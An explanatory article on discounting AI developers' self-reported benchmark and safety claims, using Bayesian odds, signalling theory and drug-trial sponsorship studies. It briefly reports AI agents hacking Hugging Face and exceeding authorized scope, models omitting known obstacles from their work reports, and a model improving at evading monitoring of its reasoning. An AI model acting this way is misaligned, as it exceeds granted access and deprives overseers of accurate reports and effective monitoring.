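# How to weigh AI developers' claims about their own models when they profit from being believed

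## What do AI developers claim, and what do they gain from being believed?

A few developers build the most capable AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They also publish most of the evidence about those models, including how well they write software, what harm they could do if misused, and whether they follow instructions. Outside organizations test the models too, but developers test them first, and nobody else can measure some of what they report. Developers publish this evidence while they are selling the models and raising money on the strength of them.

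A capability claim is a developer's statement about what its model can do. A safety result is a developer's statement that the model lacks a dangerous ability, behaves as intended or has adequate safeguards. Either is self-reported when the developer both produced and published the result.

### The claims

The most familiar capability claim is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, its new top model, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper one for everyday work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI said Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task.

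Developers also describe what their models do inside the company. They might report the share of the company's code that a model writes, or the hours it saves an engineer. With its November launch, OpenAI made a less specific claim, that many of its employees turn to Sol first for both technical and non-technical work. IBTimes UK's report of the claim gives no number, and outsiders have no way to count how many employees do this.

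Developers also claim that their models contribute to discoveries. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the previous top model in September, OpenAI wrote that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. "Helped" could mean finding the proof or tidying up someone else's.

Some claims are warnings. OpenAI grades its models against danger thresholds that it set itself, with "High" below "Critical". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, quotes the company's finding that both new models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities.

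OpenAI also makes a reassuring claim about safety. After its agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) hacked into the software platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

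### How a score comes about

Whoever runs a benchmark makes several choices before producing a score, and the November comparison between Astra and Fable shows most of them.

A benchmark score depends on which tasks someone decides to count. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model in place of the main one. This difference alone probably doesn't spoil the comparison. If Fable averaged *s* on the 113 tasks and would have averaged *m* on the other nine, including them would change its average by 9(*m* − *s*)/122. Even with perfect marks on all nine, Fable could close a gap of 5.5 points only if *s* were below about 25%. If Fable would have failed the nine tasks, excluding them raised its score.

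Test results also depend on the harness, the software around the model, which includes its prompts, tools, memory, retries and scoring. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the harness of Codex, its coding product. It reported that the two changes together made task completion 1.9 times as fast on Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks. Some of that gain comes from the harness, but the combined figure doesn't show how much.

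Computing budget is the easiest choice to overlook. Developers offer an effort setting that controls how much intermediate reasoning a current model produces before it answers. More effort costs more and tends to raise the score. OpenAI ran Astra at a setting called "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at its maximum. Astra's own top setting is apparently higher, since OpenAI used a maximum setting for it on another test in the same launch. The comparison may well favor Fable on score, but it favors Astra on cost, because the 5% figure is relative to Fable's most expensive mode. Fable would be cheaper at a lower setting and might lose only a few points, so a buyer would want to see that comparison before believing in a twentyfold saving.

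The model tested may not be the one on sale. Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and the tested version can differ from the commercial one in its training or its safeguards. OpenAI's 48% figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards", a configuration that ordinary customers did not have. OpenAI stated that condition only for Sol, the older model, so it is unclear whether Astra's 0% comes from a test under the same conditions.

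Finally, somebody picks the scoring rule. The 5.5-point lead is on a partial-credit measure, which rewards a half-finished assignment. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, has a main measure that gives zero to a submission with a material factual error such as an invented citation. A stricter rule again applies to a figure that OpenAI reported for AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports: Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. What would the ordinary average over single attempts be? If every question were equally hard for the model it would be the fifth root of 0.625, or about 91%. If the model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, it would be 62.5%. The same answers can therefore support a headline anywhere between those two numbers, depending on how the questions vary. (OpenAI chose the harsher presentation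 here, to its credit.)

Who wrote the test and who ran it also matter. Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, created AA-AnalystAgent, though OpenAI published the 62.5% result. OpenAI both wrote and ran GDPval v2, on which Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 points, and LifeVal, on which Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost.

### Where the claims appear

Developers usually announce a new model in a launch post, which is marketing material that includes figures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with the heading "A new standard for professional work" and covers office documents, coding, cybersecurity, safety and prices. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, and is much longer and drier than a launch post. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September,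 has chapters on attempts to trick the model into forbidden answers, invented facts and deception of users, and it includes outside tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research.

System cards include much that a marketing department would leave out. For example, thezvi quotes findings from the November card that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, and that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Someone who reads only launch posts could form a rather different idea of a model than someone who reads only system cards.

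Executives make claims in interviews and on stage, where they don't have to explain how they reached them. A company about to sell shares to the public also makes claims in a prospectus (in the United States, a Form S-1), and investors can sue over misstatements in it. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reported that Anthropic predicted in its prospectus that AI would transform every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet had, and also warned that its models could develop faster than the company can keep them safe.

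### What belief is worth

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first developer of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to list on the Nasdaq exchange. It priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* put the base deal at $81.3 billion, the largest public offering on record. It valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares that employees and others have yet to receive. In its closing statement, Anthropic (2026) reported raising $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares, and $119.5 billion including a private sale to seven technology companies, among them Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, and Google, which competes with Anthropic.

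The price of such a company depends heavily on what people expect its models to do. In May 2026 private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The Paypers (2026) reported that prospective buyers estimated its value at up to $2 trillion in early October. Their estimates fell to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and some fell to as little as $1.1 trillion after a drop in technology shares. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported that the stock then rose from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to a high of $122.18 on 3 December.

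Those swings affect the wealth of the people who make the claims. Anthropic's seven founders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering for just under $2 billion. The Paypers put their remaining combined holding at about 10% of the company, or some $150 billion at the offer price, so a one-dollar move in the share price changes their wealth by about $1.8 billion. TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026) relayed estimates by Hill, a platform that tracks shares in private companies, that 96% of Anthropic's employees hold more than $1 million in stock and about 600 hold more than $100 million. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings as soon as trading began. If Hill's estimates are even roughly right, nearly everyone who tests Claude or writes its system cards owns a lot of Anthropic stock.

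Anthropic has set up a check on its profit motive. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. A trust of "financially disinterested trustees" has general authority to elect a majority of the board, though the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trust may restrain the company's large decisions, but it is less clear how it would influence small ones, such as the choice of an effort setting in a benchmark chart.

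OpenAI is more exposed because it still has to raise the money. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a listing planned for 2026, and accounts of the reason differ. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which relays the *Financial Times*, attributes the delay, to the first half of 2027, to Anthropic's flotation. Concern about AI safety fits the dates better as an explanation. By 26 October, weeks before that flotation, KJZZ had reported that Altman called a 2026 listing "ill-advised" amid such concern, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) dates the postponement to the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

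Meanwhile, OpenAI has turned to private investors. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Deutscher (2026) covered the first $11 billion on 6 November in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. TechCentral.ie reports that the company has an operating loss of around $13.5 billion a quarter, so it needs to raise money often.

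Developers cite model launches in these talks. According to a Reuters source cited by The Paypers, OpenAI told investors in October that growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, with annualized revenue at $50 billion and on course for $70 billion by the end of the year. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report from early December, puts the figure at $50 billion still at the end of November. The *Journal*'s sources largely blamed the lackluster debut of GPT-6.2, but that model came out on 17 November, so it can explain only the last two weeks of a two-month stall.

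"Annualized revenue" is also self-reported, and it depends on how the developer chooses to calculate it. OpenAI, for example, adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. It forecasts actual revenue of $35 billion for 2026.

Competition strengthens these incentives. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, with charts that named Anthropic's model as the one to beat. The timing may be coincidence, but two of Reuters' sources said OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic listed. Some of the news outlets covering these companies also have financial ties to them. Anthropic gives money to NPR, which produced the WGCU and KJZZ stories, and the *Journal*'s owner licenses content to OpenAI. Both outlets disclose these ties.

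### Pressures that conflict

A developer speaks to several audiences at once, and they do not all want to hear the same thing.

| Audience | What the developer gains if they believe it | Which way that pushes its claims |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Subscriptions and usage fees | Capability and reliability up, cost per task down |
| Investors | Capital at a higher valuation | Capability and growth up; in a prospectus, risks spelled out at length, since omissions invite lawsuits |
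| Recruits and staff | Skilled people who join and stay | Progress up; safety up as well, for those who care about it |
| Regulators | Permission to keep training and selling, or rules that suit the company | Danger down and safeguards up; danger up where the company wants regulation |
| Rivals | A reputation for being ahead | Scores up, details of method down |

The conflict is plainest in cybersecurity, where customers will pay for skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. OpenAI advertised a 100% score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and Hindustan Times reports that the company is preparing models specially for the cybersecurity market. The same skill takes a model over OpenAI's Critical threshold, where a high score starts to cost the company money. OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet to the GPT-6.2 models and tightened its internal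 security. Safeguards that block attackers will also block some legitimate requests from paying customers.

So a developer has a motive to score high on the benchmarks in its launch post and low on the tests behind its danger ratings. It could do both without publishing a false number, because scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through such means as better prompts, more attempts and more computing time. A company will gladly make that effort for its launch benchmarks, but on a danger test a half-hearted attempt gives the more convenient result. GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, and Sol did not. Sol's result suits the company, which is a reason to ask how hard the testers tried but isn't evidence that they held back. On the Astra rating, thezvi, a tough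 critic of OpenAI, gave the company credit for "admitting this rather than dodging".

Good safety results are also worth money. The Hugging Face incident seems to have kept OpenAI from listing in 2026 and brought a lawsuit from the state of California in the week of Anthropic's debut. But an alarming rating can also work as an advertisement, as critics suspected of Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos model. A bank choosing a model to find vulnerabilities in its own software might read "Critical" as a recommendation. OpenAI stands to lose some sales and gain others from that rating, so its interest alone doesn't show whether the rating is too high or too low.

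## How much should a source's interest change what an observer believes?

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, and it can put a value on a statement whose speaker profits from it. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 30% chance that a claim is true means odds of 3 to 7, and each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by one number:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

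The number in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing.

Suppose an observer gives a developer's new model a 30% chance of being able to close a company's monthly accounts without help. A university group with nothing to sell tests it. The group would announce success with probability 0.9 if the model can do the work and, since honest testers make mistakes, with probability 0.1 if it can't. An announcement of success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the odds from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of about 79%.

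Suppose the developer makes the announcement instead. It too would announce success with probability 0.9 if the claim were true. But if the claim were false, it would still announce success with probability 0.6, because it wants the sale and can probably find a month in which the books came out right. The ratio is only 1.5, so the observer's belief rises from 30% to 39%.

An outside tester then runs a trial that a capable model passes with probability 0.8 and an incapable one with probability 0.1. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 8, which raises the observer's probability from 39% to 84%.

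All these probabilities are invented. The hard one to estimate is the chance that the source would make the announcement if the claim were false. The table varies that probability and holds the others constant.

| Chance of an announcement if the claim is false | Belief after an announcement | Belief after silence | Belief after an announcement and a passed outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 5% | 97% |
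| 0.3 | 56% | 6% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 10% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 30% | 77% |

An interested source's silence can be more informative than its announcement. If the developer tried the task and the observer knows it, then with the chance at 0.6, an announcement raises the observer's belief by 9 points, while silence lowers it by 20. The outside test makes the developer's honesty matter much less. The beliefs of two observers who disagree about the developer could be anywhere from 30% to 79% before the test, but are both between 77% and 97% after it.

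The test deserves its full ratio of 8 only if its result doesn't depend on what the developer wants. A tester paid by the developer may be tempted to please it, as a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat found. Repetition by the developer is even weaker evidence. A company that has made a claim once will almost certainly repeat it, true or not, so if the same claim appears in a launch post, a system card, an interview and a prospectus, the last three statements add almost nothing. An observer who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each statement would wrongly reach 68%.

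### Why a motive refutes nothing

In the bottom row of the table, the developer is so eager that it would make the announcement as often if the claim were false as if it were true, so the observer learns nothing and stays at 30%. For belief to fall below 30%, the announcement would have to be more likely if the claim were false than if it were true. A motive to exaggerate doesn't have that effect by itself, because a developer with a true claim has the same motive to announce it.

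A developer's interest in being believed is a fair reason to give its announcement little weight, but not a good reason to think the announcement is false. Rejecting a claim because of the speaker's circumstances is a mistake that logicians call a circumstantial ad hominem. Anyone who did this consistently would have few sources left, because rival developers gain when people doubt the claim, and so may a critic with a book or newsletter to sell.

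A source's motive matters only to the extent that readers have to take its word. If a developer publishes a mathematical proof that anyone can check by computer, readers can judge the proof without considering the developer's financial interest. That interest matters a great deal when the developer reports that its engineers save ten hours a week, because readers have little other evidence.

A company's wording can be evidence against its claim. OpenAI said in November that "many" of its employees turn to Sol first. If the share had been 90%, the company would probably have given the number, so its absence makes a very high share less likely.

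An observer can also discount a claim twice. Someone who starts out 30% confident in a company's claim because "companies always exaggerate this sort of thing" has already allowed for the company's interest, and shouldn't then give the announcement less weight for the same reason.

### When talk is free

How likely a company is to make a false claim depends on what it would lose by making the claim and whether anyone can check it. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, starting with the case worst for the listener, called cheap talk, in which the speaker loses nothing by making a statement and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, after which the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better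 by changing its behavior, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

In a simple version, a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A customer wants to spend in line with the true quality, and the developer wants the customer to spend as if quality were 0.1 higher. The customer can't rely on exact reports. If the customer believed them, a developer whose model had quality 0.5 would report 0.6. The customer would learn to subtract 0.1, the developer would learn to add 0.2, and so on.

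The developer can still be believed if it uses only two words, "ordinary" for quality below 0.3 and "excellent" for quality above it. The customer spends an amount equal to the average quality each word implies, which is 0.15 for "ordinary" and 0.65 for "excellent". A developer at exactly 0.3 wants the customer to spend 0.4, halfway between those amounts, so it gains nothing by switching words. Below 0.3, the developer prefers to say "ordinary" because "excellent" would lead the customer to spend more than even the developer wants.

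If the developer wanted to exaggerate by only 0.01, up to seven grades could survive. At 0.25 or more there is only one grade, and the message carries no information at all. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that communication can tell the receiver more when the two sides want more similar things. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

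Developers and customers share some interests, since a customer who buys a model that can't do the job will cancel. But someone who plans to sell shares next week wants buyers to think well of the company whatever the truth is. Talk alone can't inform anyone in that case, because every company would say whatever raised the share price. An executive's remarks on stage about a future model are close to this case, though people do remember some failed predictions.

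In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender also has a selfish reason to be honest. Before it learns the truth, it too expects to do better in the equilibrium with the most grades. A developer would therefore want to commit in advance to reporting accurately, if it could. One way to commit is to invite outside testers before anyone knows the results.

### When readers can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on communication into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently started the work on disclosure in 1981. They assumed that a source can withhold information but can't lie about it. A company is in roughly that position when it reports a public benchmark score for a model that anyone can buy.

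Under that assumption, silence looks bad. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that the firm with the best information discloses it, so the audience infers that the silent firms have something worse. The best of the remaining firms then has a reason to disclose too, and so on. Suppose five developers score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on the same test. If they all kept quiet, buyers would assume an average of 70, so the developers with 90 and 80 publish. The average of the silent ones drops to 60, so the developer with 70 publishes, and then the one with 60 publishes to avoid an assumed 55. Only the developer with 50 stays silent, and buyers can infer that it has the lowest score.

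By this reasoning, a reader should notice which standard benchmarks a launch post omits. If a developer published a benchmark score for each of its last three models but not for its new one, the new score is probably disappointing.

But the argument works only if readers know that the result exists. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not future earnings. One of his answers was that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

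A developer can gain by hiding a bad result even if readers have only a little doubt that it ran the test. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and readers are 90% sure a developer ran a certain test. In equilibrium, every developer that scored below 24 stays silent, and readers treat silence as a score of 24. If readers are only 50% sure, the cutoff rises to 41. In both cases, a developer that scored 5 benefits from silence because readers think it may not have run the test. A developer can also skip a test whose result it fears, and then truthfully say that it has no result.

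Companies sometimes withhold information for innocent reasons. Dye distinguishes information that only moves the share price from proprietary information, whose release could change what the company earns. Details of how a developer trained a model could help its competitors, so it might withhold them however good the model is. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses another exception, in which the firm isn't sure what its audience would like to hear. An AI developer whose model scores high on a hacking test faces this uncertainty.

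### Statements that cost something

A claim is more believable if making it would be expensive for a company that knew it was false. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million in extra sales if customers believed its claim, and it promises a refund to any customer for whom the model fails at the advertised task. The refunds would cost $1 million if the claim is true and $10 million if it is false. The offer is profitable only if the claim is true, so customers can believe the claim without trusting the developer. Economists call this a costly signal. A lavish launch event does not support the claim in this way, because it costs the same whether or not the model works.

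Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, combined messages that carry no penalty for misreporting with messages that do. As the penalty shrinks, his model approaches pure cheap talk, so credibility is a matter of degree. A false figure in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, and a false benchmark score can embarrass the developer if someone reruns the test. An unverifiable remark in an interview might carry no penalty.

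A statement against interest harms the speaker even if it is true. Suppose a developer would admit to a flaw with probability 0.3 if the flaw existed and 0.02 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 15, so an observer who gave the flaw a 30% chance should raise that to 87% after the admission. The admission is strong evidence even though the developer would usually keep quiet about a real flaw, because it had almost no reason to invent one. OpenAI found that its two November models were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, and this finding is credible for the same reason.

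The observer has to check that an admission actually hurts the company making it. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking ability, for example, may not hurt OpenAI. A company might also concede a small fault so that people will believe it about a large one.

### Picking from true results

The theory so far applies even when every published number is accurate. For example, a developer can exaggerate a model's ability through selective reporting, which means publishing only the favorable part of a larger set of results.

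Suppose a developer tests a model on 20 benchmarks and its true score on each is 70. Measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 67 and 73. On a pass-or-fail benchmark with 230 tasks, chance in the selection of tasks is enough to produce about that much variation. The developer publishes the five highest scores. On average, the highest will be 5.6 points above the true score, and the next four will be 4.2, 3.4, 2.8 and 2.2 points above it. The published scores will therefore average about 73.6, which overstates the model's performance by 3.6 points. If the previous model also had a true score of 70 on each benchmark and all 20 of its scores are already public, the new model will appear better even though the two perform equally well.

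A reader who knew that these were the best five of 20 scores could subtract the 3.6 points. The correction would be 2.3 points for the best ten of 20 and 5.6 for the single best. But the reader usually sees five scores and doesn't know how many others there were. The 20 scores could also all come from one benchmark, if the developer tried four harnesses at five effort settings and published the combinations that scored highest.

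Rerunning the published tests exposes some of this selection. If the scores were high because of lucky runs, new runs will score lower, even though nobody lied. If they were high because those benchmarks happen to suit the model, a rerun will reproduce them. Only new tasks, or the results the developer left out, would show that the model does worse elsewhere.

### What sponsorship did to drug trials

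Drug companies also test their own products and use the results to sell them, and researchers have been measuring the effect since the 1990s. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

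Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to determine whether sponsors understate harms.

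The reviewers couldn't trace the difference to the usual flaws in a trial. Random assignment and follow-up of patients were about as good in sponsored studies as in the others, and blinding, which keeps people from knowing who got which treatment, was better. A reader checking the methods against a standard checklist would have missed the bias.

More recent trials show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those funded partly by industry. But heavily cited trials aren't typical, because successful treatments attract citations.

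How much to discount a sponsored trial depends on why sponsored trials are favorable 1.27 times as often as independent ones. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent trials favor a drug 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Then 50% of independent trials will be favorable, and 63.5% of sponsored ones. If all the extra favorable results come from drugs that don't work, the likelihood ratio of a favorable trial falls from 4 to 1.7. But companies may pay for trials of better drugs. If 72.5% of the drugs they test work, 63.5% of sponsored trials would be favorable even with the likelihood ratio still at 4, and they would need no discount.

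*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor, which competed with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three trials with other funding.

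Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, compared with an average advantage of 0.35 over the comparison treatment. She also found that companies choose better drugs to test and weaker drugs to compare them with, so a comparison that ignored those choices would have confused their effect with that of the funding.

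Differences in dose, length of trial and type of patient explained about 4% of the gap on Oostrom's central estimate, though the share could be as high as 45%. Unpublished trials seem to explain much more. She estimated that including them would shrink the gap by about half under one set of assumptions and about 90% under another. These figures are rough because she had to guess what the missing trials looked like from the 77 unpublished ones she could see.

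Researchers can count the missing trials more directly when a regulator has a complete list. In the United States, drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in seeking approval, state in advance how they will analyze it, and submit the results. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals.

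| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 94% of the published trials positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication inflated it by about a third. In the 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as positive, the main outcome the company had specified in advance was not statistically significant. Nine articles omitted this outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable result.

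These counts give a real likelihood ratio to compare with the invented ones. A trial that the FDA judged positive had a 97% chance of appearing in a journal as positive, and any other trial had a 31% chance, so the ratio is 3.2. Seeing a positive article should have raised a reader's confidence that the trial had really succeeded from 51% to 77%. Non-publication was much stronger evidence that a trial had not succeeded, since only one of the 23 unpublished trials was positive. But someone who read only the journals couldn't have known that those 23 trials existed, which is the problem Dye described.

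Turner and colleagues didn't know why the trials went unpublished. The companies may have held them back, or journal editors may have turned them down. The study covers only one class of drugs, doesn't examine side effects, and may count as unpublished a few trials that appeared only in articles combining several trials. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers pooled the FDA's data, so a reader who dismissed their benefits as marketing would also have been wrong. *Reporting bias in medical research* found similar selective reporting in studies of treatments for 40 medical conditions.

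Registration seems to have helped. In 2005 the leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, and a 2007 US law required public registration of many trials. Oostrom found a smaller effect of sponsorship after 2005. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier study on 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the unsuccessful trials, up from 11% for the older drugs on a slightly different count. The published trials overstated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10, and by about zero when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Four drugs are a small sample, and lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials could account for some of the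 change.

### From drugs to AI models

An observer can't just take Oostrom's 49% off a developer's benchmark score. That figure measures the gap between a drug and its competitor in one branch of medicine, and much of it comes from a publishing system that AI developers mostly bypass by posting results on their own websites. But the mechanism behind the gap also applies to AI developers. A developer that runs many tests and chooses which to publish is in the same position as the drug companies, and no independent editor or reviewer checks its launch post.

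The biggest difference from drug trials is that outsiders can often repeat an AI developer's test. Oostrom gives the average cost of a late-stage drug trial as $35 million, and the median time from registering a trial to publishing it as four years. Anyone with an account and some money for computing can run a public benchmark on a commercial model, often within days, and outside groups regularly do. This makes it riskier for developers to publish false scores, so the scores they do publish are more believable. Outsiders can also run a well-known benchmark that a launch post omits, whereas nobody could recover the results of an unpublished drug trial without the FDA's files or the company's help.

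Outsiders can't rerun tests to check claims about models or data they can't get. They can't test a checkpoint the company never released or a model with its safeguards switched off, and they can't count the hours the company's engineers save. A developer's statement about its own staff is still close to cheap talk, even if its benchmark scores are easy to check. Unlike in drug trials, the questions in public tests can also end up in a model's training data, in which case every rerun will reproduce the inflated score.

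AI results also go out of date faster than drug results. A drug's molecule stays the same after its trials, and doctors still prescribe Prozac, which the FDA approved in 1987. OpenAI, by contrast, replaced GPT-6 Astra as its top model after about two months. An outside result that arrives six months late may accurately describe a model that few people still use.

Comparisons between rivals probably need the most care. Oostrom's gap was 83% when she compared trials with different industry funders, and 39% for industry-funded trials against trials that no company sponsored. She attributes the difference to opposing incentives, since each company wants its own drug to win. When OpenAI's chart shows its model ahead of Anthropic's and Anthropic's chart shows the opposite, both could accurately report tests that each company chose and ran in its own way.

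The drug studies offer almost no guidance on how much to discount safety results. Lundh and colleagues couldn't tell whether sponsorship affects reports of harm, and Turner's two studies covered only whether the drugs worked.

AI developers have no equivalent of the FDA's complete list of trials, so an outsider who sees five good scores can't tell whether the company ran five tests or 50. A developer could fix much of this by publishing a list of its planned tests before running them. It could still keep the questions secret and even withhold some scores, and readers would at least know which results were missing.

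## Do developers' benchmark scores hold up when outsiders test the same models?

The simplest way to check a benchmark score is to run the same benchmark on the same model. The research institute Epoch AI did this for eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that are meant to be too hard for non-experts even with web search. Epoch took the best model it had tested from each developer and compared its own score with the published one. The models came out between 2023 and 2025, so all are old by now.

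| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
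| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. (Mistral published no GPQA score for its model, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.)

A modest exaggeration could still have escaped notice, because a gap counted as significant only if it was at least about twice Epoch's standard error, which means 4 points for Grok 4 and 6 for Claude Opus 4.1. Across all eight models, the published score was higher in six cases, which would happen by luck about one time in seven. The average gap was 0.7 points, or 1.1 without Mistral. If the errors in the eight comparisons are independent, that average has a standard error of about 1 point. The results are therefore consistent with anything from no exaggeration to an average exaggeration of about 2.5 points, which would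 lead few customers to choose a different model.

GPQA Diamond is also a risky test to cheat on, because so many people run it. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that it was the most popular benchmark in Western developers' launch announcements in 2025. Honest scores on GPQA Diamond don't guarantee honest scores on a test that few others run. For example, Meta denied reports in 2025 that it had boosted Llama 4's results by publishing scores from an internal version of the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" benchmark results, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Meta has the largest positive gap in Epoch's table, but the gap is well within the noise, so the GPQA rerun neither supports nor refutes the accusation.

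Repeating Epoch's exercise on current models would reveal less. In its launch table for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed GPQA scores for six models from three developers, all between 92.6% and 96.0%. The test has 198 questions, and chance in which questions were chosen gives scores at that level a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the test barely distinguishes these models.

### How set-up changes a score

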